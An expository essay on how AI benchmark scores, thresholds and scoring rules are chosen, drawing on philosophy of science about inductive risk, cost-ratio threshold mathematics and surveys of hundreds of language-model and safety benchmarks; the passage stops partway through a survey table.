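# How AI benchmarks get their thresholds, datasets, prompts and scoring rules: research convention and deployment risk

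## What has to be decided to build a benchmark

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method, used to compare AI systems. The tasks may be exam questions, photographs to label, software bugs to fix, or requests that a system should refuse. Researchers run each system on the same tasks and publish the scores, often on a public ranking called a leaderboard. Developers report these scores when they release a model, and buyers consult them when they choose one.

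*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) traces the modern benchmark to the late 1980s and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), a research funder within the US military. DARPA had funded work on machine translation and object recognition that fell far short of what researchers had promised, and it needed a way to measure progress. It adopted the Common Task Framework, in which every group worked on the same narrow problem with the same public data, and the finished systems were tested on examples held back from training. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) builds on a definition by Raji and colleagues that retains the idea of a shared task. It defines a benchmark as a combination of test data and metrics that a community of researchers typically chooses as a common framework for comparing models.

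Each benchmark score depends on many design choices. A design choice is anything the makers could have decided differently, such as the wording of an instruction, the number of questions or the pass mark.

### From one question to a published score

GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four possible answers each, is about as simple as a benchmark for language models gets. It is the running example in Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, by a research group that runs its own tests of other organisations' models. Imagine that the set contained a much easier question: which gas makes up most of the Earth's atmosphere, (A) oxygen, (B) nitrogen, (C) argon or (D) carbon dioxide? Between that line of text and a published percentage lies a measurement pipeline, which Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, an audit of cybersecurity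 benchmarks, write as a nested function:

S = A(E(I(m, P(D))))

S is the score and m is the model. The function is evaluated from the inside out, and each stage takes the previous stage's output as its input.

D is the dataset. Somebody decided to include a question about the composition of the air, chose three wrong answers and how plausible they should be, and recorded B as the correct answer. If B is wrong, the error affects every later stage.

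P is the prompt specification, which turns the stored question into the text the model receives. OpenAI's public library for running benchmarks, *simple-evals*, adds an instruction to think step by step and end with a line giving the answer's letter in a fixed format. Another OpenAI library, gpt-oss, puts the question first, followed by a request for the answer's letter, and doesn't fix the format of the last line.

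I stands for inference, which means running the model. Evaluators set the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each next word is. Default temperatures ranged from 0 to 1 across the libraries that Epoch AI compared. Evaluators also limit how much text the model may produce. If a model reasons at length about nitrogen and reaches that limit before giving a letter, its response is scored as no answer.

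E covers extraction and scoring. A short program searches the response for a letter and compares it with B. If the model wrote "nitrogen" without a letter, a strict program finds nothing, and the evaluators must decide whether to count the answer as wrong or leave the question out of the total.

Aggregation (A) for GPQA-Diamond is a plain average, so one question moves the score by about half a percentage point. Evaluators usually repeat the whole run several times and average the results.

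Berriche and colleagues divide the stages from P to A into nine settings, and changing any of them can change S even if the model m stays the same.

The pipeline stops at a number. To call a model good, or safe enough to release, somebody has to add a threshold t, a cut-off that turns a graded quantity into a verdict:

V = pass if S ≥ t, and fail if S < t

If the score counts failures, the inequality is reversed. None of the five stages determines t. A model that scores 75% passes if t is 70% and fails if t is 80%, even though its answers are the same. Thresholds can also be applied within the pipeline. A grader who rates each response from 1 to 5 for harmfulness and counts 4 and 5 as unsafe applies a threshold at stage E, before any averaging.

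### Ability, harm and risk

The meaning of a high score depends on the kind of benchmark. A capability benchmark measures what a model can do, and a safety benchmark measures what harm it may do. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026), a review of 210 safety benchmarks, calls capability benchmarks descriptive and safety benchmarks normative. In its example, GPT-5 is plainly more knowledgeable than GPT-2 but may still be less safe, because it could help somebody design a weapon and GPT-2 could not. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, divides evaluations more finely. Besides capability evaluations, it lists safeguard tests, in which testers try to get past a model's protections, and propensity evaluations, which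 measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way.

One dataset can serve both purposes. Scale AI and a centre at NIST, the US standards agency, built DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, models answered about 50% of the questions correctly, and the best about 67%. The developers also found that models mostly answer questions they recognise as potentially dual-use. A more accurate model is a better chemistry tutor and possibly a more dangerous one, so an accuracy threshold alone cannot show whether the model is safe.

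Deployment risk is the harm to expect when people use a system, built up from how often each kind of failure occurs and how severe its consequences are. Over a population of uses it can take the form of a sum:

R = Σ (pₖ × fₖ × sₖ)

Here pₖ is the prevalence of requests of kind k, fₖ the share of them on which the system fails, and sₖ the severity of a failure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an assistant gets 2% of medicine doses and 2% of recipe conversions wrong. Doses make up 1% of requests and recipe conversions 10%, and a wrong dose is 50 times as bad as a wrong conversion. Out of a million requests, the assistant gives 200 wrong doses and 2,000 wrong conversions. Weighted by severity, the doses account for 10,000 units of harm and the conversions for 2,000. On a benchmark with equal numbers of each question, the assistant would score 98% on both. Such a benchmark can at best provide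 fₖ, so pₖ and sₖ have to come from other sources.

### What a score can support

Even f needs care, because the benchmark measures the failure rate on test items, while the risk depends on the failure rate on real requests. External validity is the degree to which a result found under test conditions holds in real use. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the standard example of image classifiers, which are much more likely to recognise a cow on grass than on a beach. They would score highly on a test set made up mostly of cows on grass, but that score would be a poor guide to how well they recognise cows on beaches.

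Construct validity is the degree to which a score supports claims about the ability or property that the benchmark's makers say it measures. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, treat a benchmark as a task and a metric that together stand for a phenomenon. In GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer grade-school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the recorded answer. A model that had memorised the answers would score perfectly without reasoning. How much validation a score needs therefore depends on the claim. *Measurement to Meaning* (2025) first asks whether the claim concerns a criterion, such as accuracy on such word problems, or a construct, such as reasoning. Raji and colleagues argued in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) that no benchmark can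 stand for general ability, because every dataset is specific, finite and tied to a context.

Some inferences are safe on statistical grounds alone, and Freiesleben and Zezulka set out when. The test items must be independent of the model, which rules out training on them. They must be independent draws from one population of questions, and there must be enough of them. The average over the test set then estimates the average over the whole population. How close the estimate comes is a matter of arithmetic. For a model that would get 75% of all such questions right, a random sample of 198 gives a 95% margin of

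1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 / 198) ≈ 0.06

or six percentage points either way. This carries the score over to more questions of the same kind. A claim about scientific reasoning, or about the questions that a hospital's staff will put to the model, needs further evidence.

### Four reasons for a choice, and a test

Benchmark makers can base a design choice on deployment risk. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests mean accuracy for judging typical performance and worst-case statistics for assessing risk. In its example, a firm that screens job applicants should choose its metric according to whether it is more concerned about missing strong candidates or letting weak ones through.

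Benchmark designers also choose tasks for ease of measurement, which depends on money, time and what a computer can grade. In *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026), Epoch AI describes the usual reasoning benchmark as a set of text-only tasks that are easy to grade and take experts no more than several hours. Benchmarks that depart from this format take more time and money to make. Automating the grading also favours testing abilities that a machine can score.

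Benchmark builders also have to consider whether their scores will be comparable with other results. Developers had been reporting scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects, from set-ups that differed too much for a fair comparison. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models responded with *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024), a leaderboard that used simple, standardised prompts and published every prompt and prediction.

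Finally, a convention is a choice that people keep mainly because others in the field made it and results must stay comparable. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) describes how benchmark practices become "sedimented design choices" that later seem natural or inevitable. Convention overlaps with comparability, but comparability is a reason to keep a choice only while researchers still learn something from comparing new scores with particular old ones. If they no longer make those comparisons, the choice is just a convention.

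Since almost any choice can be defended afterwards on almost any of these grounds, it helps to ask whether the makers would change the number or setting

- if the stakes of an error changed,
- if measuring became cheaper, or
- if no earlier results existed.

If a choice depends on the stakes, that suggests it was made because of deployment risk. If it depends on cost, that suggests ease of measurement. If it depends on earlier results, the reason could be comparability or convention, and evidence that someone still uses the comparison favors comparability. More than one reason can apply to the same choice. The makers' notes are useful evidence, but what they did when one of these conditions actually changed is better evidence.

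The choice of how many times to run each model is easy to explain. When Epoch AI compared companies that host the same models, it ran each model four times on GPQA-Diamond instead of the usual 8 to 32, and it gives cost as the reason. Established practice evidently did not fix the number, and cheaper computing would raise it. Epoch AI runs most models 16 times for the scores on its public site, so how the result will be used also has some influence.

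Safety engineering offers a clear example from outside AI of a threshold based on the harm a failure would cause. Safety Integrity Levels, as Yu and colleagues explain, express acceptable risk as a target probability of dangerous failure. The more damage a failure would do, the lower the target must be. Engineers would need a target even if nobody had published a result, and cheaper testing gives them no reason to change it.

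A few-shot prompt shows the model some solved examples before the real question. Evaluators adopted it to test base models, which are trained only to continue text and follow bare instructions poorly. Examples with worked steps also let such models reason before answering, as RLHF Book's *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation* recounts, and scores in mathematics and reasoning rose. The case for including examples weakened once developers began training models to follow instructions. OpenAI's notes to *simple-evals* call few-shot and role-playing prompts "carryovers from evaluating base models" and favour a simple instruction with no examples, as a better reflection of realistic use.

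Yet the results table in the same library reports DROP, a reading-comprehension test, with three examples in the prompt. The stakes don't explain this choice, because no particular harm is tied to a reading score of this kind. Nor does expense, since examples make every prompt longer. Given their stated preference, the maintainers would have used no examples if they had no earlier results to match. The remaining explanations are comparability and convention, and the evidence is mixed. The table does let a reader compare OpenAI's o3 with GPT-4 Turbo, a model from a year earlier. But o3 at its default setting scored 80.6 on DROP and GPT-4 Turbo scored 86.0, which is hard to read as a measure of progress. The maintainers also consider the test saturated for their newer models, meaning that it no longer separates strong ones, and report it "for completeness". By the time OpenAI stopped adding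 new models to the table in July 2025, the three examples looked much more like a convention than a useful comparison, though the maintainers give no reason for them in the library and a group that still relied on the old DROP scores could fairly disagree.

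## Why the right threshold depends on the cost of errors

The stakes bear more directly on a threshold than on the number of examples in a reading test's prompt, because people act on the verdict. A short argument leads from there to the conclusion that whoever sets a threshold has to consider what errors will cost:

1. A verdict needs a cut-off.
2. Unless the score separates the two groups perfectly, moving the cut-off trades false alarms against missed cases.
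3. The best trade depends on what each kind of error costs.
4. So no cut-off is neutral about consequences.

Suppose a buyer wants a model that would correctly answer at least 75% of all questions like those in GPQA-Diamond, and sets the pass mark on its 198 questions at 75%. By luck, a model whose true rate is 72% will pass about 17% of the time, and a model whose true rate is 78% will fail about 15% of the time. If the buyer raises the mark to 80%, the weaker model will pass less than 1% of the time, but the stronger one will fail about three times in four. The better mark depends on whether the buyer loses more by accepting a poor model or by rejecting a good one. With ten times as many questions and a 75% mark, both error rates would drop below 0.2%. But the extra questions would cost money, and models with true rates closer to 75% would still be misclassified more often than these two.

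### Inductive risk and Jeffrey's reply

The philosopher of science Rudner (1953) argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that how strong the evidence for a hypothesis must be depends on how serious a mistake would be. Scientists accept or reject hypotheses as part of their job, he reasoned, and because evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, they have to decide when it is strong enough. In his examples, a factory inspector should be very sure before accepting that a drug contains no lethal amount of a poison, but can be less sure that a batch of belt buckles is sound.

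Statisticians make a decision of this sort when they choose a significance level, which limits how often a test will report an effect that does not exist. In 1953, Rudner quoted a textbook's statement that the usual levels of 5%, 1% and 0.3% had "become established in practice without any rigid theoretical justification". Scientists were therefore already following a convention where his argument called for a judgment about harm. He did not claim that scientists consciously weigh the consequences when they pick a level, and left that question to the sociology and psychology of science. His argument likewise gives benchmark makers a reason to set thresholds according to the harm errors would cause, but it is not evidence that they have done so.

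Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, rejected Rudner's premise that scientists accept or reject hypotheses. His example was the hypothesis that a batch of polio vaccine contains no live virus. If a physician wants to give the vaccine to children and a veterinarian wants to give it to pet monkeys, the evidence could be good enough for the monkeys but not for the children. A scientist who either accepts or rejects the hypothesis for both uses will fail one of them. Applying the strictest standard to everybody doesn't help, because it would reject the hypothesis even for uses where the evidence is good enough. Jeffrey concluded that scientists should report how probable the hypothesis is, and that the physician and the veterinarian should each combine that probability with their own stakes.

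Rudner had anticipated this reply. He wrote that a scientist who reports a probability of 99% accepts the hypothesis that the probability is 99%, so the same problem arises again. Jeffrey answered that scientists shouldn't "accept" hypotheses about probabilities either, though he considered the objection one of the most serious to his view. He also admitted that his proposal needed a satisfactory theory of probability and that it didn't look much like science as people know it. Textbooks on electrodynamics, for example, state Maxwell's equations as laws, without assigning them a probability.

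*Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (Douglas, 2000) found a different weakness in Jeffrey's division of labour. Douglas took the term "inductive risk" from the philosopher Carl Hempel, meaning the chance of being wrong in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis, and argued that scientists run this risk well before they have a result to report. Her main case is a 1978 study at Dow Chemical, in which toxicologists gave rats dioxin for two years and looked for tumours in the livers of the females. Pathologists re-examined the same slides in 1980 and 1990 and got a different tumour count each time. In 1990, the seven pathologists settled their disagreements by majority vote, and their count led to looser regulation in Maine. A pathologist who classes borderline growths as harmless makes dioxin look safer and puts the public at risk, while one who classes them as cancerous may burden industry with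 needless rules. Regulators see only the totals, so they cannot correct for that choice.

People who label messages as harmful or harmless for a benchmark will also meet borderline cases. If they tend to label those cases one way, every probability that a developer later checks against the labels will have the same bias.

Douglas set limits to her argument. She held that scientists need not consider social consequences when they are almost certain, or when a mistake would affect nothing outside the research itself, and that wanting a hypothesis to be true is still a bad reason to believe it. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with critics that Rudner's original argument was faulty but defends its conclusion for scientists who advise governments, arguing that the practical demands of giving advice force them to make value judgments.

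Karaca (2021), in *Values and inductive risk in machine learning modelling*, argues that people who build a machine-learning classifier make value judgments even if they follow Jeffrey's advice by having it output a probability and letting somebody else decide what to do. Training requires a loss function, a formula that sets how much each kind of mistake counts, and the data alone cannot settle which formula to use. The builders judge how serious each kind of mistake is when they choose the formula, and the users judge this again, perhaps differently, when they decide whether to adopt the model. How much this distorts the probabilities is in dispute. Karaca notes that in a parallel debate about climate models, the philosopher Wendy Parker replied that such arguments exaggerate the influence of social values on estimates of uncertainty. Jeffrey's advice still works well for the final cut-off,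 which a developer can leave open, but less well for labels and loss functions, which somebody has to fix before the model can output any probability.

### The best threshold equals the cost ratio

A user who has a probability and knows how bad each kind of error would be can calculate where to set the threshold. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) sets out the mathematics for binary classifiers, which sort cases into two classes by comparing a score with a threshold.

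They start from a model that Anders Ångström devised in 1922 for weather warnings. Acting on a warning costs C, whether or not the storm comes. Failing to act when it does come costs L, which is larger than C. Even somebody with perfect foresight would pay C before a real storm, so the avoidable cost of a missed storm is L − C, and the avoidable cost of a false alarm is C. Dividing everything by L and writing c for C/L gives the avoidable cost of each outcome, here for a filter that looks for harmful messages:

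| | Filter lets it through | Filter flags it |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless message | 0 | c |
| Harmful message | 1 − c | 0 |

The two costs add up to 1, so c, the cost ratio, is a false alarm's share of the combined cost of one false alarm and one missed case. If a miss is m times as bad as a false alarm, then c = 1/(1 + m). Equal costs give c = 50%, a miss nine times as bad gives 10%, and a miss 99 times as bad gives 1%.

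The expected regret is the average avoidable cost per case:

R = c × (1 − π) × (false alarm rate) + (1 − c) × π × (miss rate)

Here π is the prevalence of harmful messages. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless messages that the filter flags, and the miss rate is the share of harmful ones that it lets through.

The threshold that minimises R is c itself, provided that the scores are calibrated, which means that 20% of the messages with a score of 0.2 really are harmful, and so on for every other score. Flores and colleagues prove this with calculus, but a single message is enough to show why. Suppose the message has probability p of being harmful. Flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × c, and letting it through has an expected cost of p × (1 − c). Flagging is at least as cheap when

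(1 − p) × c ≤ p × (1 − c), which simplifies to p ≥ c.

A user who thinks a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm should flag any message that is at least 10% likely to be harmful. If a miss is 99 times as bad, the threshold drops to 1%.

The calibration condition matters in practice. *A Machine-learning based Probabilistic Perspective on Dynamic Security Assessment* (2019) applied a cost-based threshold to predictions of whether an electricity grid was operating securely. The threshold reduced risk when the scores were calibrated but left it high when they were not, especially where one kind of error cost far more than the other. A developer who reports raw scores as if they were probabilities can therefore cause harm even if every user knows the right value of c.

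Users may also disagree about c, or doubt that a single number can express it. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) discusses courts deciding whether to detain defendants before trial. Releasing somebody who then offends or fails to appear in court harms other people and the justice system, and detaining somebody who would have done neither may violate that person's rights. Weighing these harms against each other is a moral question, and some philosophers object to including rights violations in a sum of expected costs at all. *Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice* (2022) recommends weighting the two errors by their harms if the harms are comparable, and reporting them separately if they are not.

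There is one common situation in which c drops out of the comparison between systems. Suppose that moderators can review exactly K messages a day, so that every filter must flag K. If P messages are harmful and a filter catches T of them, it raises K − T false alarms and misses P − T harmful messages. Its total cost is

c(K − T) + (1 − c)(P − T) = cK + (1 − c)P − T

K, P and c are the same for every filter, so the filter that catches the most harmful messages has the lowest total cost, whatever the cost ratio. The cost of errors still affects how many moderators to hire, and therefore K.

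### Two message filters

The difference between counting errors and weighing them can be large when harmful cases are rare. A service might carry 1,000,000 messages, of which 1,000 are harmful. Filter A catches 60% of the harmful messages and has a false alarm rate of 0.02%. Filter B catches 95% and has a false alarm rate of 1%. The filters could be two products, or one product at two thresholds.

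| | Filter A | Filter B | No filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful messages caught | 600 | 950 | 0 |
| Harmful messages missed | 400 | 50 | 1,000 |
| False alarms | about 200 | 9,990 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 99.94% | about 99.0% | 99.9% |

Filter A is more accurate than filter B, which is less accurate than no filter at all. If a miss costs m times as much as a false alarm, the total cost, in units of one false alarm, is 400m + 200 for filter A and 50m + 9,990 for filter B. These are equal when 350m = 9,790, so B has the lower total cost when m is above about 28, or equivalently when the cost ratio c is below about 3.4%. Few people would put m as low as 28 if a false alarm delays a joke by a minute and a miss lets a threat reach a child. But m could easily be below 1 if a false alarm blocks an urgent message to a doctor and a miss lets through a crude insult.

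Accuracy cannot register any of this, because it corresponds to one fixed cost ratio:

Accuracy = 1 − 2R, with c = 1/2

Filter A makes 600 errors per million messages, so R = 0.0003 at c = 1/2, which corresponds to an accuracy of 0.9994. Flores and colleagues point out that a court that judged its sentencing tool by accuracy would be treating wrongful imprisonment and wrongful release as equally bad, contrary to most legal and ethical traditions. Language-model benchmarks often have a related problem when they give no credit for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", because guessing then can't lower a model's score.

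*Does the evaluation stand up to evaluation?* (2023) shows with an example that choosing a metric by asking which error is worse can fail, and the filters show it too. Suppose a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm. The catch rate, which tracks misses, favours B. But the total cost is 4,200 units for A and 10,490 for B, because B raises so many more false alarms. The choice needs at least rough numbers for the costs.

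The right threshold also depends on the prevalence, the share of messages that are harmful, which has to come from outside the benchmark. If 10,000 of the million messages were harmful instead of 1,000, B would become the better choice once a miss was about 2.8 times as bad as a false alarm.

### Scoring for uses that nobody can foresee

Benchmark makers can fairly object that they don't know where a system will be used. The same filter may serve a children's game and a political forum, much as Jeffrey's vaccine might go to children or monkeys. No single published threshold can suit every use. This also applies to capability measures, such as the length of task an AI agent can complete, which researchers commonly report at a 50% success rate. But benchmark makers can still score a system across many cost ratios when they can't choose one.

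One way to do this has existed for decades. The Brier score, which meteorologists have used since 1950, is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, with 1 for a harmful message and 0 for a harmless one. Lower is better. If a filter gives a harmful message a probability of 0.7, the squared error is 0.3² = 0.09. Now imagine users with every possible cost ratio between 0 and 1, each of whom sets the threshold at c. Those with c above 0.7 let the message through, and each of them pays 1 − c. Averaged over all the users, the cost is 0.045, exactly half of the squared error. The same holds for every message, harmful or harmless, so

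Brier score = 2 × (average of R over all cost ratios from 0 to 1)

Flores and colleagues include the factor of 2 in their appendix but omit it from the theorem in their main text. Omitting it doesn't change how systems rank. Log loss, another common score, also averages regret over cost ratios, but it gives more weight to extreme ones, where one error is hundreds or thousands of times as bad as the other.

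An average over every cost ratio includes many that no real user holds. Melissa Assel and colleagues, who work in medical statistics, made this complaint against the Brier score in 2017. They preferred decision curve analysis, a method in which researchers plot a test's net benefit at each threshold that a clinician might plausibly use:

Net benefit = (true positives − false positives × c/(1 − c)) / (number of cases)

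Multiplying the number of false alarms by c/(1 − c) converts them into the equivalent number of missed cases. At c = 1%, message filter A is as useful as a filter that catches 598 cases per million messages with no false alarms, and filter B is as useful as one that catches 849. At c = 10%, the figures are 578 for A and −160 for B, so a service with that cost ratio would do better to switch B off.

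Flores and colleagues reproduced the simulation behind the complaint. A highly specific test, which raises few false alarms, had a much better Brier score than a highly sensitive test, which misses few cases (0.14 against 0.41). But at a threshold of 5%, the sensitive test had the higher net benefit (0.17 against 0.10). A doctor who would order a biopsy at a 5% risk of cancer would therefore choose the wrong test by relying on the Brier score.

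Their remedy is to average regret only over a plausible range of cost ratios, from a to b. The calculation needs just two squared errors:

Average regret from a to b = [mean of (y − clip(s))² − mean of (y − clip(y))²] / (2(b − a))

In this formula, y is the outcome, s is the predicted probability, and "clip" raises any value below a to a and lowers any value above b to b. Clipping works because predictions of 40% and 90% lead to the same action for anyone whose threshold is 20% or lower. In the simulation, averaging over thresholds from 5% to 20% put the sensitive test ahead, with a score of 0.12 against 0.18 (lower is better).

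A case from breast cancer prevention shows that the range of thresholds used to compare models can change which one a clinic should pick. Guidelines recommend the drug tamoxifen to women whose estimated risk of cancer exceeds a threshold, but they disagree on whether that threshold should be 1.66%, 2% or 3%. Flores and colleagues compared four models on patient records, including one they had trained specially for decisions around 2%. Over all cost ratios, that model was clearly the worst, with a Brier score of 0.0415 against 0.0263 for each of the others, so anyone relying on the ordinary Brier score would have rejected it. Between 1.66% and 3% it was the best, with about 18% less regret, and it stayed the best when the range was changed moderately. This is only one dataset, and it isn't surprising that a model does well in the range it was trained for.

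Even with a stated range, somebody has to decide how to average over it, and that choice can change which filter wins. Suppose the makers of a filter benchmark expect a miss to be m times as bad as a false alarm, with m between 10 and 100, so that c lies between about 1% and 9%. If they weight all values of c equally, the average is about 5%, above the break-even of 3.4%, and filter A wins. If they weight all values of m equally, the average is 55, above the break-even of 28, and filter B wins.

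The even spread over c that Flores and colleagues use holds the loss from a missed case fixed and lets the loss from acting vary. That suits patients who agree about the value of survival but differ about the side effects of treatment, and is less suitable for a message filter if its users differ mainly in how much harm a missed message does. When the break-even point falls inside the plausible range, the filter's makers would do better to publish that point, or the full counts of both errors at several thresholds, than to declare a winner. Users could then apply their own weights to the errors, as Jeffrey wanted. If the makers expected a miss to be 50 to 500 times as bad as a false alarm, they could declare B the winner, because its loss is lower throughout that range.

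### What researchers report

These methods are easy to use, but few researchers use them. Flores and colleagues surveyed 2,610 papers from the 2024 ICML (machine learning), FAccT (fairness and accountability) and CHIL (health) conferences. Among the papers with binary classifiers, 55.8% at ICML, 61.3% at FAccT and 33.6% at CHIL reported accuracy. At CHIL, 78.8% reported AUC-ROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. The Brier score and log loss appeared in fewer than 15% of papers overall and fewer than 5% at ICML.

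Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model, coded the papers. A stronger model rechecked those that Haiku had identified as containing binary classifiers, and the researchers checked a few by hand. They found that the coding was good for accuracy and AUC-ROC but sometimes a matter of judgment for precision and recall. These checks are enough to trust the broad pattern, but not the exact figures. The survey gives weaker support to the researchers' claim that most of these metrics don't fit the decisions people make with the classifiers. The stronger model suggested that nearly all the papers concerned separate decisions, without a quota, but the researchers left this out of their summary because judging it required more complex reasoning.

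*Risk-based evaluation of machine learning-based classification methods used for medical devices*, a smaller review, also found little use of risk-based measures. At most three of the 30 publications it examined used them, and those were already about predicting risk. The costs of errors are unusually concrete in medicine, so a lack of interest in applications is unlikely to explain this. Yu and colleagues also criticize AI safety benchmarks for using fixed metrics that leave out how likely and how severe a harm is.

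Surveys of this kind record which metrics researchers chose, but not why. For AUC-ROC, its history suggests some reasons. It grew out of work on radar signals, and radiologists adopted it before machine-learning researchers did. Because it depends only on the order of the scores, it was useful to developers when popular methods produced badly calibrated probabilities. Good calibration methods have since become common, which removed much of that reason for using AUC-ROC, so its continued use looks like convention. But some people who report it have a better reason than habit, because many models are still poorly calibrated, and a hospital with a fixed number of intensive-care beds to fill needs a ranking of its patients more than a threshold.

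## What reviews of hundreds of benchmarks found

The survey of classifier metrics examined one design choice. Two larger reviews cover most of the measurement process, from how benchmark makers pick items to what they conclude from the scores. The reviewers seldom found makers tying these choices to real use or to the harm an error would cause. The makers may have been following convention, but they would have built much the same benchmarks if they had only wanted an inexpensive test. Distinguishing these explanations requires knowing the makers' reasons or what they did when circumstances changed.

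### 445 language-model benchmarks

Bean and colleagues began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search left 2,189, and GPT-4o mini, a small language model, narrowed these to 522. Twenty-nine specialists read them and kept 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. For each benchmark, the specialists recorded how its makers defined what it measured, chose the items, scored the answers and justified the result.

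Two reviewers separately coded a random sample of 46 papers, to show how far the answers depended on who was reading. Because people can agree by luck, the team used a statistic that allows for it, the Brennan–Prediger kappa:

κ = (P − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

P is the share of papers on which the two reviewers agreed, and k is the number of possible answers. On a yes-or-no question, two people guessing at random agree half the time, which gives a kappa of 0. Agreement on 80% of papers gives 0.6. The mean kappa over 30 questions was 0.524, which the team describes as moderate, but kappa varied a good deal between questions.

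| Finding | Share of benchmarks | Kappa for the question |
|---|---|---|
| Makers took all items from readily available data | 12.3% | 0.122 |
| Makers took some items this way | a further 27.0% | 0.122 |
| Complete real-world tasks | under 10% | 0.146 |
| Makers gave evidence of construct validity | 53.4% | 0.305 |
| Exact matching, at least in part | 81.3% | 0.512 |
| Comparison with human performance | 32.4% | 0.610 |
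| Uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% | not reported |

The figures on sampling and realism, which are the most directly relevant to deployment, are the least reliable. Reviewers agreed on the sampling question for only about 56% of papers, even though the team counted two reviewers as agreeing if their lists of methods overlapped by more than 30%. Another team could get quite different percentages. On realism, fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, such as turning a plain question into a working database query, but on a separate question the reviewers classed 119 benchmarks, about a quarter, as realistic in themselves.

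The low numbers for realism still matter because only 23 makers compared their benchmark's results with results from a more realistic setting. An example would be comparing a model's score on medical exam questions with how well it supports doctors at work. Using whatever items are at hand can also distort a score in ways that are easy to miss. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics contest that bans calculators. Its problems use numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on it would not predict how well the model handles larger numbers.

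Exact matching with the recorded answer was the only metric in 40.7% of the benchmarks. The reviewers agreed fairly well on this question, so we can be fairly confident that exact matching was common in the conference papers of those years. The review leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, which could well be more closely tied to the companies' own deployment decisions.

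### 210 safety benchmarks

One would expect deployment risk to shape the design of safety benchmarks more than that of other benchmarks. Yu and colleagues collected safety benchmarks from conference proceedings and preprints, and coded them in batches until new batches revealed no new practices. They reached that point after 160 benchmarks and continued to 210 to confirm it. This method is better for finding out which practices exist than for estimating how common each one is. They cross-checked each other's coding and settled disagreements by discussion, but published no agreement statistic. They ask readers to treat their counts as "indicative trends".

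They found that 170 of the 210 benchmarks (81%) test only for predefined risks, for instance with a fixed list of prompts already known to make models misbehave. Another 33 look for new forms of risks that researchers anticipate. Five test for problems well known elsewhere in machine learning that safety testers tend to overlook, such as models performing worse on data unlike their training data. Only two found risks that nobody had foreseen.

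For 166 benchmarks (79%), the main or only result is a pass or fail rate. If such a benchmark covers both insults and instructions for making a nerve agent, each counts as one failure. Thirty-six benchmarks grade severity. For 14 of them, the developers justified the grades with earlier research, an industry standard or an AI usage policy. For the other 22, they relied on their own judgment, used labels from a language model or gave no reason. In 143 benchmarks (68%), the model answers isolated messages, although people often harm themselves or others with a chatbot's help over a long conversation. Seventy-nine benchmarks (38%) base their definitions or measures on an outside framework, a regulation or a social standard.

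Deployment risk evidently had some influence on what these benchmarks test, since every one of them is about some kind of harm. Its influence is much harder to find in how they score answers, though the count of 36 may make the benchmark makers look more careless than they were. A benchmark devoted to a single grave danger, such as help with biological weapons, has little use for a severity scale, and its makers may have considered severity when they chose the subject.

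### How people use the scores

Whether these designs are a problem depends partly on how people use the results. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *More than Marketing?*, interviewed 19 people in the United States about this in September 2024. Eight worked in research, eight on products and three in policy. All of them used benchmarks to compare models, but they disagreed about how much a better score mattered.

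The researchers wanted better scores. One said that a paper won't get published if its method doesn't beat the benchmark. The people working on products and policy wanted to know whether a model was good enough, which they couldn't determine by comparing scores. One described legal benchmarks that had no threshold and whose scores gave no basis for setting one. All the models scored between 70% and 80%, and this person couldn't say whether a firm should rely on such a model or wait for one that scored 95% or 99%.

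Product teams did count bad scores against a model. After a sharp drop, they could look for the cause or end the project, but they rarely decided to launch on the basis of a high score alone. This is sensible when a test's external validity is unknown, since a model that fails simple tasks is unlikely to manage hard ones, and a model that passes them may still fail in use.

Several interviewees had responded to higher stakes by designing their benchmarks differently. One developed safety benchmarks inside a company because the company's own policy defined what was unsafe there. Another, who worked on medical benchmarks, had found that scores on multiple-choice questions were a poor guide to performance in the clinic. So at least some makers change the design when an error would have consequences, as one would expect if deployment risk guided them. The interviews can't show how common this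 is, because Hardy and colleagues recruited largely through professional networks and public posts, and nearly all the participants were men.

### The reasons makers give

A few researchers have asked the people who build and run evaluations to explain their choices. The most useful numbers come from *Deconstructing NLG Evaluation* (Zhou, Daumé and colleagues, 2022). The researchers interviewed 18 people working on systems that generate text and surveyed 61. They asked survey respondents to rank the considerations that guided their evaluations. The table gives the share who ranked each consideration in their top three.

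| Consideration | All | Academic | Non-academic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing standards and practices | 55% | 67% | 43% |
| Availability of datasets and metrics | 36% | 45% | 26% |
| Maintaining performance in deployment | 29% | 12% | 46% |

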